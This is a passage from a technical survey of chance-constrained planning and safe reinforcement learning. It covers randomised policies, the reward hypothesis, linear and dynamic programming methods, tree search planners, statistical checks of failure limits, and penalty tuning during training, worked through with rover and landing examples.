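A randomised policy can do better than B. Suppose the rover chooses at random before it sets off, taking C with probability 0.31 and A otherwise. It fails in 0.31 × 3% + 0.69 × 0.1% = 1.0% of runs and earns 0.31 × 20 + 0.69 × 10 = 13.1 on average. Mixtures of A and C fill in the line between them on the graph, so the best randomised policy earns as much as the upper bound, which closes the duality gap.

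The gain can be much larger. If C earned 1,000, the same lottery would earn about 317, while the best single route within the limit would still earn 12. The gap keeps growing with C's reward, so deterministic policies can do arbitrarily worse, as Chatterjee and colleagues warned.

Even with a closed gap, a penalty doesn't determine the right lottery. At λ ≈ 345, A, C and every mixture of them are worth 9.66, so an ordinary planner given this reward can return either A, with a risk of 0.1%, or C, with a risk of 3%, as an optimal answer. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls "seriously flawed" the argument that solving the penalised problem at the best λ must solve the constrained one because that λ converts the constraint into reward at the correct rate. The penalised problem is an ordinary MDP, so it always has an optimal deterministic policy, even when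 every deterministic policy is suboptimal for the constrained problem.

He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy breaks even on average, but only the equal mixture still does so if the opponent can change strategy in response. Similarly, the planner needs the one mixture of A and C that would still be best if λ could change in response. λ should rise if the rover takes C so often that it breaks the limit, and fall if the rover takes C so seldom that it leaves some of the allowed risk unused.

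Shen and colleagues worked out what such lotteries look like when the agent makes many decisions. They require that, from every safe state, the agent stays safe for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − Δ. Under some continuity assumptions, they prove that an optimal policy never has to choose between more than two actions in any state. In each state s, it solves

maximise over a₁, a₂ and w: w Q(s, a₁) + (1 − w) Q(s, a₂)

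subject to: w P(s, a₁) + (1 − w) P(s, a₂) ≥ 1 − Δ,

where w is the probability of taking a₁, Q is the expected return after an action, and P is the probability of then staying safe for T steps. They call this a flipping-based policy. Two actions are enough for the same reason as with the three routes: the best average for a given risk lies on an edge of the convex hull, and an edge joins two points.

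By another of their theorems, flipping helps over any interval where the best reward a deterministic policy can earn is a strictly convex function of the risk bound, meaning that each extra unit of risk adds more reward than the last. A mixture of two policies then earns strictly more than any deterministic policy under the same bound. The three routes have this property, since going from A to B adds about 2.2 units of reward per percentage point of risk, and going from B to C adds 4.

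In a small simulation, Shen and colleagues steered a point past two round danger zones towards a goal. The reward was higher the closer the point stayed to the goal. At a failure probability of 17%, the best deterministic policy went around the zones and earned a reward of 0.87, while the flipping-based policy earned 1.83. The flipping-based policy sometimes cut through the gap between the zones and offset the danger by taking a wider detour the rest of the time. Above a failure probability of about 22%, a deterministic policy could go through the gap every time, so the flipping-based policy no longer had an advantage.

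They also tested flipping in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid. They trained policies with four existing learning algorithms under different cost limits, then used a linear program to choose two policies and the odds of using each. As their theorem predicts, the combined policy earned more than the original algorithm only at cost limits where the reward curve was convex.

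These tests limited the average cost, so they support flipping under an expected-cost constraint more directly than under a chance constraint. Shen and colleagues also measured how often the robot collided within 3, 10 or 30 steps, and found that collisions were more frequent when the cost limit was higher. But each measurement used only 25 trajectories, and the algorithms weren't designed to minimise the probability of collision.

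The linear program also doesn't match the policy that was run. It treats reward and cost as weighted averages of the two policies' values, which is exact if the robot picks one policy at random at the start and keeps to it. The algorithm instead picks again at every step. A robot that switches at random between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right could hit it, even if both policies are safe on their own. The measured improvements suggest that this did little harm in the tests, but the program's averages don't guarantee that.

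Choosing a level of danger at random is also hard to defend to the people affected. Szepesvári writes that in many applications randomisation is "just too hard to sell", and gives autonomous driving as an example. With a carefully controlled random number generator, engineers could reproduce a decision afterwards, but they still couldn't say who was accountable for it or why this car took the dangerous road. If the rover were a vehicle with passengers, 31% of journeys would carry a 3% risk, three times the stated limit, because of a draw that had nothing to do with the passengers or the road. If the limit applied after the draw instead of before it, C would be forbidden and randomising would gain nothing.

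The lottery can be defended on the grounds that it harms no more people than B. Over 1,000 journeys, both lead to ten failures on average, but the lottery earns 13.1 units of reward per journey instead of 12. Before the draw, every passenger faces the same 1% risk as on B. The operator of a large fleet may not need a draw, since it could send 31 of every 100 vehicles along C by a fixed rota. A single mission can't use a rota, so its designer has to either defend the lottery or take B and give up 1.1 units of reward.

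Requiring deterministic policies also makes the problem computationally harder. Szepesvári shows that, with limits on average totals, checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the limits is NP-hard. If policies can randomise and all the totals share one discount factor, the check can be done with a linear program.

### A penalty without bound

A designer who can't decide how bad a failure is may be tempted to make λ very large. *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* analyses this case for rovers that have to navigate for thousands of steps, without discounting later costs. It proves that, as the cost of failure grows without bound, the policy with the lowest expected cost becomes the one with the lowest failure probability. The proof divides a policy's expected cost by the cost of failure, so all other costs shrink towards zero and only the failure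 probability is left.

Minimizing the probability of failure is a different goal from keeping it at or below 1%. The three-route rover takes A for every λ above 345. If it could also stay at home, with no reward and no risk, a large enough λ would keep it there, whereas under the 1% limit it would still take B. Raising λ without bound therefore produces the safest available policy, which never fails if some policy has no risk, but it can't express a limit of 1%.

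The result also depends on leaving out the discount factor. With discounting, a later failure counts for less, so the agent could prefer a policy that fails more often but later, however large the penalty.

### Can a reward express any goal?

The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. A chance constraint is a natural test case because it is easy to state and engineers use it, but no penalty for failure reproduces it in the three-route problem.

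The designer can also add terms to the reward other than a penalty for failure. With λ = 400, a bonus of 9 for taking route B makes B worth 17, so the rover takes it. But the designer has to know beforehand that B is the right answer. If a storm raises B's failure probability to 1.2%, the constrained rover switches to A, while the rover with the bonus still takes B, which is now worth 16.2. So a reward can often lead to the same choice as a limit in one environment without enforcing that limit when the environment changes.

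*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies which tasks can be expressed in a given environment by a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It gives an efficient method that constructs such a reward for a task or determines that none exists. None exists, for example, for a task with two states and two actions that requires only that the agent take a different action in each state. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines tasks with several objectives, tasks that are sensitive to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. The instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state" is modal, and the paper proves that a single reward of this kind typically can't express it.

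Szepesvári's argument concerns constrained MDPs, which, unlike ordinary MDPs, may have no single deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. In his example, a run starts in a left-hand or a right-hand state, and moving from left to right earns a reward but uses up something that the constraint protects. Runs that start on the right build up a surplus of it. If 60% of runs start on the left, the agent there should move with probability two thirds. If all runs start there, it should never move. The left-hand state is identical in both cases, so no reward attached to states and actions can make one behaviour uniquely best in the first case and the other in the second. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) similarly concludes that a reward that stays the same over time can't express a wider class of goals, which includes constrained MDPs.

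Szepesvári reads the hypothesis mainly as advice to concentrate on problems with one objective because this will speed up progress. He thinks this advice works best in moderation and that the problems people care about are usually easiest to specify with several objectives, but he doesn't conclude that researchers should abandon single rewards.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identify the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of lotteries over histories, where a history is everything that happens in a run. Four of the conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of expected utility. The fifth requires that adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed discount factor for that step. They prove that a ranking satisfies all five axioms exactly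 when some reward and some discount factors, both depending only on the latest step, reproduce it.

Abel and colleagues' two-state task violates the fifth axiom. So do some goals that penalise variable returns, where the best action depends on what the agent has earned so far. Bowling and colleagues point out that adding information about the past to the state can fix the violation for these variable-return goals. The yes-or-no variable that records whether a run has failed adds such information, and it turns the failure probability into an ordinary expected sum.

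A hard limit on that probability has a deeper problem, because it violates the independence axiom. This axiom requires that, if someone prefers one lottery to another, they must still prefer it after mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportions. With Δ = 1%, the designer prefers B to A. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the rover gets its chosen route or is sent on a route D, which earns 14 and fails with probability 1.5%:

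- B mixed with D earns 13 and fails with probability 1.25%, which is over the limit.
- A mixed with D earns 12 and fails with probability 0.8%, which is within it.

The designer now prefers the mixture with A to the mixture with B, although D is the same in both. Expected utility can't produce this reversal, because mixing in D halves the difference between A and B without changing its sign. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal for constrained MDPs. Letting the reward depend on more of the history can't solve the problem, because the probability of failure depends on all possible histories, not on any single one. A planner could track the remaining risk budget in the state and forbid actions that exceed it, but the limit would then be enforced by restricting actions rather than by penalizing failure.

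The limit also violates the continuity axiom. Suppose the designer ranks any route over the limit below any route within it, so B comes first, then A, then C. Continuity requires some mixture of B and C to be exactly as good as A. But B's probability of failure is already at the 1% limit, so any chance of C, however small, puts the mixture over the limit and makes it worse than A. With no chance of C, the mixture is just B, which is better than A, so no mixture is exactly as good as A.

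One reply is that the objective is at fault for these violations, so they don't count against the reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues lean this way, concluding that constrained MDPs don't always fit their notion of a goal, and their theorem assumes that people can express goals rationally. The three routes show why someone might accept this reply. Preferring B to A implies a penalty for failure of less than 222 units of reward, while preferring B to C implies a penalty of more than 400. A designer who prefers B to both therefore has no consistent view of how bad a failure is.

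The coin and route D also cause the replanning problem that the rover had in the cave. Before the toss, the rover plans to take A if it avoids D. Once it has avoided D, a fresh 1% limit allows B, so it abandons that plan. If it carries its risk budget forward instead, the danger of D still counts even though the rover has escaped it, so it has only 0.5% left and must take A.

Defenders of the limit can answer that the designer never meant to assign failure a fixed penalty. A regulator who allows a fleet one failure per hundred missions is rationing failures across the fleet. If half the vehicles have to use D, it makes sense for the other half to take less risk, just as one factory's emissions reduce what is left for others under a shared cap. Independence is also open to dispute, and Bowling and colleagues note that it made people sceptical of von Neumann and Morgenstern's results at first.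 This defence works well for a rule that an outside authority imposes on many runs, but it is harder to accept as an account of what a single agent making a single journey ultimately wants.

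## Computing a policy when the model is known

If the transition probabilities and rewards are known, a planner can in principle compute the best policy that satisfies the chosen risk bound. Dynamic programming normally finds the best action in each state separately. That doesn't work when the bound applies to the whole run, because the risk allowed in one branch then depends on the risk taken in the others, as it did for the rover at the gully.

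Suppose a rover's first drive takes it to one of three craters with equal probability, and each crater offers a detour to an extra sample. The table gives invented figures for what each detour adds, averaged over all runs:

| Crater | Added return | Added failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.5% |

If Δ is 1% and there are no other dangers, the best deterministic policy makes the detour only in craters 2 and 3, for a gain of 9. If a rockfall then raises the risk of the detour in crater 3 to 0.6%, any two detours together would exceed the limit, and the best policy makes only the detour in crater 1, for a gain of 6. The rockfall changes what the rover should do in craters 1 and 2, even though nothing in those craters has changed.

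### A linear program for randomised policies

When failure ends the run and the policy may randomise, a linear program solves the problem exactly. Its unknowns are probabilities. Let xₜ(s, a) be the probability that, at step t, the agent is in state s and takes action a. Together these numbers form the policy's occupancy measure. The program is

maximise over x: Σ γᵗ xₜ(s, a) T(s, a, s′) R(s, a, s′), summed over all t, s, a and s′,

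subject to:

- Σₐ x₀(s₀, a) = 1, where s₀ is the starting state;
- Σₐ xₜ₊₁(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ xₜ(s, a) T(s, a, s′), for every step t and every safe state s′;
- Σ xₜ(s, a) T(s, a, s′) ≤ Δ, summed over all t, s and a, and over every s′ in F;
- xₜ(s, a) ≥ 0.

The equation for s′ sets the probability of being in a state equal to the probability of having just arrived there. The line with Δ adds up the probabilities of all moves into the failure set. This sum equals the failure probability because failure ends the run. If runs continue after a failure, using the yes-or-no variable that records whether the agent has failed makes the two equal again.

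The objective and constraints are all linear in x, so standard software can find the optimum. The policy then takes action a in state s at step t with probability xₜ(s, a) / Σₐ′ xₜ(s, a′).

For the rover at the boulder field, let p be the probability of taking the boulder route. With Δ = 0.05, the risk constraint is 0.1p + 0.01(1 − p) ≤ 0.05, so p can be at most 0.44. The expected return, 90p + 89.1(1 − p), increases with p, so the program chooses the boulder route with probability 0.44, which gives an expected return of 89.5.

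Solution time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but that size is often the obstacle. A grid of 10,000 cells with 100 possible moves and 50 steps has 50 million unknowns. Ayton and Williams add that the planner must compute every reward and cost before it can start solving. For their underwater vehicle, each of these may require a separate simulation of the environment.

### Deterministic policies

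The planner can rule out randomized policies by adding a binary variable for each state-action pair and allowing only one action per state. This turns the linear program into a mixed-integer program, and the time needed to solve it can grow exponentially with the number of binary variables.

The crater example shows why the problem is hard. Choosing detours is a knapsack problem, in which each item has a value and a weight and the task is to pack the most value without exceeding a total weight. With 30 craters there are over a billion combinations. If the rover may randomise, it only has to rank the detours by return per unit of risk and work down the list, making the last one with some probability. With the original figures, it would always make the detour in crater 1 and make the detour in crater 2 with probability 0.8, for a gain of 9.6. A deterministic rover following the same ranking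 would take crater 1, find that nothing else fits, and gain only 6, although a gain of 9 is possible.

Khonji reports that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with a horizon of two, as in the crater example. He therefore gives a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme. For any ε the designer chooses, it returns a policy that satisfies the limit and whose reward is at least 1 − ε times the optimum, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/ε.

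The method rounds expected rewards down to a grid of values. Working backwards, it records for each state and each value the lowest execution risk at which the agent can earn that much. In the crater example, the entries for the start would include a gain of 6 at a risk of 0.6%, 9 at 1.0% and 10.5 at 1.1%. The planner picks the largest gain whose risk is within Δ, here 9, and reads off the actions that produced it. Only the rewards are rounded, so the rounding can reduce the return but can't push the risk above Δ.

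Khonji's method assumes that rewards are never negative, because otherwise no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum unless P = NP. It also assumes "local transitions", meaning that each state shares possible futures with at most a small, fixed number of other states at the same step. If two states lead to the same successor, their best plans may use different actions there, but a deterministic policy can use only one. The method therefore handles such states in clusters, which is practical only if the clusters are small.

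This second assumption excludes many practical planning problems. On an open grid, neighbouring cells soon lead to the same places, so the clusters grow with the map. The assumption holds when each state records its full history, as for the vehicle on Europa, because no two states share a future, but the number of states becomes very large. The running time is also long. For the simplest version, with two outcomes per action, ten steps and ε = 0.1, Khonji's formula gives more than ten billion operations for each pair of state and action, before constant factors. A more elaborate version avoids exponential growth in the number of outcomes. Khonji reports no experiments, and the result is mainly of theoretical interest because it identifies a class of problems in which the hardness comes from requiring the exact optimum.

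### Searching for the right penalty

Ono and colleagues built their planner around dynamic programming, which copes with far more states than a general linear program. They replace the failure probability with the expected number of steps in F, the upper bound from Boole's inequality, and then search for the penalty that keeps it within the limit. Since they minimise a cost, the penalised problem at a given λ is

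J(sₖ) = min over a: [ g(sₖ, a) + λ · 1{sₖ ∈ F} + Σ T(sₖ, a, sₖ₊₁) J(sₖ₊₁) ],

where g is the cost of a step and the sum runs over the possible next states. The procedure is as follows.

1. Solve the problem with λ = 0. If the resulting policy is already within Δ, return it.
2. Find the policy with the lowest possible risk. If even this one exceeds Δ, report that the problem has no solution.
3. Take an interval for λ whose lower end gives too much risk and whose upper end gives an acceptable amount.
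4. Pick a λ inside the interval, solve the penalised problem by working backwards, and compute the risk of the resulting policy in another backward pass.
5. If the risk is over Δ, make this λ the new lower end. If it is under, make it the new upper end.
6. Repeat from step 4 until the width of the interval, multiplied by the unused risk at its upper end, falls below a chosen tolerance. Return the policy for the upper end.

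Step 6 errs on the side of safety because the policy at the lower end slightly exceeds the limit. Step 2 computes risk as Boole's sum, so the planner may occasionally reject a problem that has a solution under the true failure probability.

For step 4, Ono and colleagues use Brent's method, a root-finding technique at least as fast as repeatedly halving the interval, which shrinks it by a factor of about a million in twenty steps. The usual alternative in constrained optimisation, the subgradient method, needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε² to come within ε of the optimum. The choice of λ affects only how many times the planner runs dynamic programming, typically 10 to 30 regardless of the number of states.

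The largest test was the Mars landing. The lander corrects its course in three stages, by up to 3,000 metres during entry, 20 metres during powered descent and 6 metres when avoiding hazards. Each correction has a random error. The state is the point where the lander would touch down without further correction. The map covers 2 by 2 kilometres at a resolution of one metre, so each stage has four million states. The failure set comes from satellite images of a real site and contains steep slopes and rocks. The cost is again the rover's drive to its science targets.

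| Risk bound Δ | λ found | Computed risk | Expected drive | Most the policy could lose to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725 | 0.990% | 637.8 m | 0.07 m |
| 0.1% | 801 | 0.016% | 644.8 m | 0.67 m |
| 0.01% | 910 | 0.0094% | 645.5 m | 0.005 m |

The middle row shows the jump between science targets that left most of the allowed risk unused. Reducing the risk a hundredfold added less than eight metres of driving. In 40 further runs with randomly placed targets and Δ = 0.1%, the planner needed 16 rounds of dynamic programming and about three minutes on average, on a desktop computer with 2 GB of memory.

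Ono and colleagues also checked the bound on the loss. They ran 100 cases of the landing reduced to its first stage, so that a computer could try all four million aiming points. The loss was within the bound in every case, and the planner found the exact optimum in 24 of them.

The duality gap and Boole's inequality both make this method conservative. To measure the effect of Boole's inequality, Ono and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of each path-planning policy on a map with obstacles. The computed risks were 8.70%, 0.95% and 0.09%, and the simulated failure rates were 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06%. Boole's inequality therefore overstated the risk only slightly at the two larger bounds. The last simulated rate is based on about six failures, too few to estimate the difference well. This doesn't put the limit in doubt, because the computed risk is an upper bound by construction, at least for the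 model that the planner used.

The same planner can help engineers design a mission. In a Moon landing with Δ = 10%, it also chose the route from Earth. When the transfer could take at most 10 days, the best route arrived at an angle of 40° and led to an expected drive of 676.5 metres. Allowing 100 days made a steeper arrival of 73° possible, which narrowed the area where the lander might come down and cut the expected drive to 648.5 metres.

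Every policy that this method returns is optimal for some penalty λ, but a designer would find it hard to choose that penalty directly. In the table, a λ only 26% higher corresponds to a risk a hundred times lower, so a designer whose guess was off by a quarter could miss the intended risk by two orders of magnitude. The right λ would also change with the map or the science targets, and the planner would find the new value without any new decision from the designer.

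Unlike a hand-set penalty, λ is also not an estimate of the loss from a crash but the penalty at which the risk limit just holds on a given terrain. At Δ = 1%, the planner's penalty for a crash was equivalent to 725 metres of driving. An engineer asked to state the loss from a crash on a Mars mission would name a far larger figure, which would favour the least risky landing site almost regardless of the drive. The planner also reports the risk of its policy, and can report that no policy is safe enough. However, the search can't find policies that no penalty selects, such as route B in the three-route problem.

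### Forward search with RAO\*

Dynamic programming visits every state, which is infeasible when the states are beliefs. RAO\*, an algorithm by Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana and colleagues, instead searches forward from the starting belief and considers only beliefs that a promising policy might reach. It finds optimal deterministic policies for finite-horizon chance-constrained POMDPs.

RAO\* extends AO\*, an older search method for problems in which the agent chooses actions and chance determines their outcomes. It keeps a partial tree of beliefs. For beliefs at the edge of the tree, it uses two optimistic estimates, one of the remaining reward that is never too low and one of the execution risk that is never too high. It uses these to select the best policy on the tree so far, expands a belief at that policy's edge, updates the estimates further up the tree, and selects again. The search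 ends when the best policy has no unexplored beliefs left. That policy is optimal because every rejected policy looked worse even with optimistic estimates.

The planner can discard an action early if even an optimistic estimate of its risk exceeds the limit. Every policy that uses the action must then exceed the limit too, so the planner can prune the whole branch. Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana and colleagues demonstrated RAO\* on restoring power supply and on autonomous science agents. *Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles* later introduced an iterative version for a car surrounded by other vehicles, each of which can choose among several manoeuvres. The car's own manoeuvres are computed in advance and stored in a library, where the planner looks them up during driving.

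Zhitnikov and Indelman criticise the pruning test because passing it is necessary but not sufficient for an action to be acceptable. Suppose the limit is 1% and the optimistic estimate of an action's risk is 0.4%. The planner keeps the action, but further search could show that its true risk is 1.3%. The planner therefore still has to verify every action it keeps. They regard this verification as an unnecessary computational burden. The test's limitation doesn't make the final policy unsafe, provided that the search runs to the end.

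Stopping RAO\* early is more dangerous because it may have underestimated the risk. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with a limit of 2/3 on the probability of a bad outcome. RAO\* has explored part of the problem and found a policy with an estimated risk of 1/4, but this estimate assumes that the one unexplored state adds no risk. That state actually adds 1/2, so the policy's risk is 3/4, and a planner that had to act at this point would break the limit. Their own planner, RAMCP, instead uses an upper bound on risk, which starts at 1 and falls only as simulations find enough histories with an acceptable outcome.

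Ayton and Williams acknowledge that RAO\* solves very large problems quickly when its estimates are good, but good estimates are hard to construct for a poorly known environment. In the worst case, each new belief changes which policy looks best, and the planner goes through every possible policy.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search needs no such estimates. It grows a tree from simulated runs, favouring actions that have done well so far or been tried few times. The planner can stop at any time and use the best policy found. Chance constraints are difficult to enforce this way because each simulated run follows only one branch, while the constraint limits the probability of failure across all branches.

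Ayton and Williams remove this obstacle in Vulcan with their test for single histories. The search starts by treating every safe history as acceptable. When a simulated history reaches the horizon, the planner applies the test and, if the history fails, deletes the last action in it. If a state has no actions left, the planner also deletes the action that led to it. Apart from these deletions, the search proceeds as in an unconstrained problem. The test's guarantee applies once the search has covered everything a policy can lead to. The same search works when the permitted risk rises with the expected reward.

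In Ayton and Williams's tests, Vulcan ran 50 to 600 times faster than methods that explore the whole state space, and over ten times faster than heuristic forward search on large problems. In its largest test, it returned a policy for a problem with about 3.5 × 10¹³ states in three minutes. Visiting them all would have required processing nearly 200 billion states per second, so it must have left almost all of them unexplored. Ayton and Williams acknowledge that the policy probably satisfies the limit up to the full horizon for likely outcomes, where the search concentrates, but may satisfy it only over the steps searched for unlikely ones. This matters when Δ is small, because unlikely outcomes can make up much of the risk.

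Vulcan also treats each history as a separate state. This adds little computation when a state already contains most of its history, as in the Europa problem. Ayton and Williams don't expect Vulcan to do well on problems with few states, many loops and long horizons.

*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) combines tree search with the linear program, which allows it to find randomised policies. Its algorithm, RAlph, follows the design of AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. For any state, a predictor estimates the future return, the future risk and which actions are worth trying. The algorithm trains the predictor on repeated runs in the known model.

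At each step, RAlph grows a tree by simulation and then solves a small version of the occupancy program on it. The unknowns are the probabilities x(h) of reaching each history h in the tree. At the tree's edge, the predictor stands in for the unexplored future:

maximise Σ x(h) × [ return so far + γᵏ v(h) ], subject to Σ x(h) r(h) ≤ Δ,

where both sums run over the histories at the edge, k is the length of h, and v and r are the predicted return and risk. Constraints like those in the full program ensure that some policy can produce these probabilities.

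In an example from Brázdil and colleagues, the limit on the probability of failure is 0.6. Action a earns a reward of 1, then fails with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, with a predicted later risk of 0.4. Action b earns nothing and has a predicted risk of 0.1. Always choosing a would carry a risk of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, which exceeds the limit. Solving the program gives a probability of 5/6 for a and 1/6 for b, with a risk of 5/6 × 0.7 + 1/6 × 0.1 = 0.6.

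RAlph draws an action from the lottery, observes the result and carries forward the remaining risk budget. Because of the lottery, it also has to subtract the estimated risk of the actions it didn't draw. Suppose it drew a and the agent survived. The failure the agent avoided had a probability of 5/12 = 0.417, and action b would have contributed 1/6 × 0.1 = 0.017. Subtracting both from the original limit of 0.6 leaves 0.167. The outcome that occurred had a probability of 0.417, so the new limit is 0.167/0.417 = 0.4, which equals the later risk assumed in the program.

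These calculations are only as accurate as the predictions. The program may have no solution because the predictor overestimates the risk or the agent has been unlucky. RAlph then raises Δ to the lowest risk it can find in the tree and continues. Brázdil and colleagues state that because they use the predictor, they can give no formal guarantee.

The experiments compared RAlph with the researchers' own version of RAMCP on two tasks. In the first, a robot collects gold in mazes and may be destroyed if it enters a trap. The second is a random walk in which the agent fails if it loses all its wealth. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs, with a time limit of one hour.

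| Problem | States | Δ | RAMCP: return | RAMCP: failures | RAlph: return | RAlph: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 1 | 20 | 10% | 30.8 | 8.2% | 46.8 | 9.4% |
| Maze 3 | 1,136 | 10% | 93.2 | 64.9% | 281.7 | 0.1% |
| Maze 4 | 6,553,600 | 10% | timed out | timed out | 1,311 | 6.2% |
| Random walk | 50 | 5% | 17.8 | 23.4% | 23.3 | 3.5% |

RAlph stayed within the limit in every test, though 94 failures in 1,000 runs are also consistent with a true risk of 11%. RAMCP, which starts each search without learned estimates, went far over the limit on two of these problems. Giving it five times as many simulations per decision in Maze 3 only reduced its failure rate to 41%. The comparison favours RAlph somewhat, because RAlph trained beforehand and the hour covered only evaluation. But in the smallest maze, RAlph created fewer than 100,000 tree nodes, including those created in training,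 while RAMCP created 16 million.

RAlph doesn't always find the best policy. In Maze 4 it earned 1,311 with a limit of 10% and 1,276 with no limit, even though every policy allowed under the limit is also allowed without it. Brázdil and colleagues explain that a strict limit keeps the search away from dangerous parts of the maze. When those parts aren't worth visiting, the search has less to cover and can reach a good policy sooner.

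With Δ = 0, RAlph sometimes had to find unusual solutions. In one small maze, a robot driving straight towards the gold could be shifted sideways into a trap. With some tuning, RAlph learned to circle through four safe cells until a random sideways shift carried the robot past the danger.

Brázdil and colleagues recommend an earlier method, from 2012, for designers who need a proof that the limit holds. This method solves a series of linear programs over the entire state space. The largest problem reported for it had 752 states.

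## Learning a policy and checking its failure probability

A planner can calculate a policy's failure probability from the transition probabilities, but a designer who doesn't know them has to estimate it from runs in a simulator or the real world. Failures are rare under any policy worth using, so even a long series of runs contains few of them. A designer who tests several policies and keeps the one with the best record is also likely to keep one that was lucky.

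### How many runs it takes to check a limit

Suppose a designer runs a finished policy n times independently and sees no failures. If the true failure probability were 1%, this would happen with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. So 299 runs without a failure support the claim that the failure probability is at most 1%, at 95% confidence. In general, a failure limit of Δ requires about 3/Δ runs without a failure, or 3,000 for a limit of 0.1% and 30,000 for 0.01%.

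Shorter tests give imprecise estimates of the failure probability. If one run in 100 fails, the estimate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval extends from about 0.03% to 5.4%. The designer could then neither accept nor reject the policy under a 1% limit.

The 299-run test also allows no failures. A 473-run test that allows one failure gives the same confidence, but the designer has to choose it in advance. If they start with 299 runs and extend the test to 473 only after seeing a failure, a policy whose failure probability is just over 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

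Policies that satisfy the limit can fail the test too. A policy with a true risk of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. If the true risk is 0.9%, the designer needs roughly 24,000 runs for an even chance of showing that it is below 1%. This is a problem for chance-constrained planning because the policy with the highest return usually has a risk close to the limit, which makes it the hardest to verify.

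All these figures hold only if the test runs resemble the runs after deployment. If a simulator's boulders are smoother than real ones, 299 safe runs in it are evidence of safety only on the smoother boulders.

### Policies that look safe by luck

Suppose a designer tests 20 policies on 100 runs each, and every policy has a true failure probability of 2%. Each has a 13% chance of showing no failures, so there is a 94% chance that at least one of the 20 shows none. The designer picks a policy with no failures and reports that result, although the policy is no safer than the others.

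The 299-run test has the same weakness. A policy with a risk just over 1% passes it 5% of the time, but with 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The designer can correct for this by testing the chosen policy on 299 fresh runs. Alternatively, they can require every candidate to complete 597 runs without a failure, which keeps the chance of any false pass below 5%.

A learning algorithm that can choose any policy has too many candidates to test them all. With 176 states and five actions, there are about 10¹²³ deterministic policies. An algorithm that keeps changing its policy to reduce failures in its training runs also favors policies that failed less often in those runs by luck, so its last training estimate of the failure probability is likely to be too low.

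### Adjusting the penalty during training

Ono and colleagues' planner looked for the right penalty weight λ by solving the whole problem again for each value it tried. A learning algorithm can't do this without a model, so it adjusts λ and the policy together. Chow and colleagues developed such a method for chance constraints. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and the algorithm repeats four steps:

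1. Run the current policy N times.
2. Score each run by its return, minus λ if it failed.
3. Change θ slightly to make the runs with high scores more likely.
4. Add η × (share of runs that failed − Δ) to λ, where η is a small step size, and set λ to 0 if the result is negative.

Step 3 can compute how a change in θ affects each run's probability without a model of the environment. This works because a run's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on θ.

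Chow and colleagues make λ change more slowly than the policy, so the policy has time to adapt to each new penalty. They prove that the method converges to a locally optimal policy if some policy stays strictly below the limit. Small changes to θ can't improve such a policy, but a very different policy may be much better. According to *CSPO* (2026), many algorithms for safe reinforcement learning are based on the same scheme with a limit on the average cost.

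In one of Chow and colleagues' experiments, a buyer has up to 20 steps to buy goods whose price starts at 1. At each step the price doubles with probability 0.65 and halves otherwise, and waiting costs 0.1. The probability that the total cost reaches 3 must be at most 5%. The table includes results for an actor-critic method, which learns an estimate of future costs alongside the policy. The last column gives the cost that about 5% of runs exceed.

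| Method | Limit | Average cost | 95th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | None | 1.177 | 4.005 |
| Policy gradient | Chance constraint | 1.994 | 2.000 |
| Actor-critic | None | 1.113 | 3.220 |
| Actor-critic | Chance constraint | 1.817 | 2.300 |
| Actor-critic | Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | 1.326 | 1.283 |

Both chance-constrained methods met the limit by a wide margin, but at a much higher average cost. The last row shows that their policies were far from the best. The policy in that row meets a CVaR limit of 3, which is stricter than the chance constraint, so it satisfies the chance constraint too. Its cost is 27% lower than that of the policy the actor-critic method found under the chance constraint. Chow and colleagues attribute a similar margin in their CVaR results to local optima.

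### Penalties as feedback control

Adjusting λ during training can also make the policy swing between too risky and too cautious. Peng, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain this by comparing training with feedback control. A controller measures an error, here

e = estimated failure probability − Δ,

and adjusts an input, here λ, to bring the error to zero.

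An ordinary penalty on the amount e by which the failure probability exceeds the limit acts like a proportional controller, with weight λ = K × e. This weight falls to zero as soon as the policy meets the limit. Suppose holding the policy at the limit takes a weight of 0.6. With K = 12, λ reaches 0.6 only when the failure probability is 5 percentage points too high, so the policy settles there. With K = 80, the excess is only 0.75 points, but λ reacts sharply to every small change in the failure probability, and the policy oscillates.

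Chow and colleagues' rule for λ acts like an integral controller because it adds up all past errors. It can hold λ at 0.6 with no remaining error, but it reacts late. λ keeps growing while the policy is too risky, so it peaks just as the policy reaches the limit. The policy therefore keeps getting more cautious until negative errors have brought λ back down, and λ may then fall too far.

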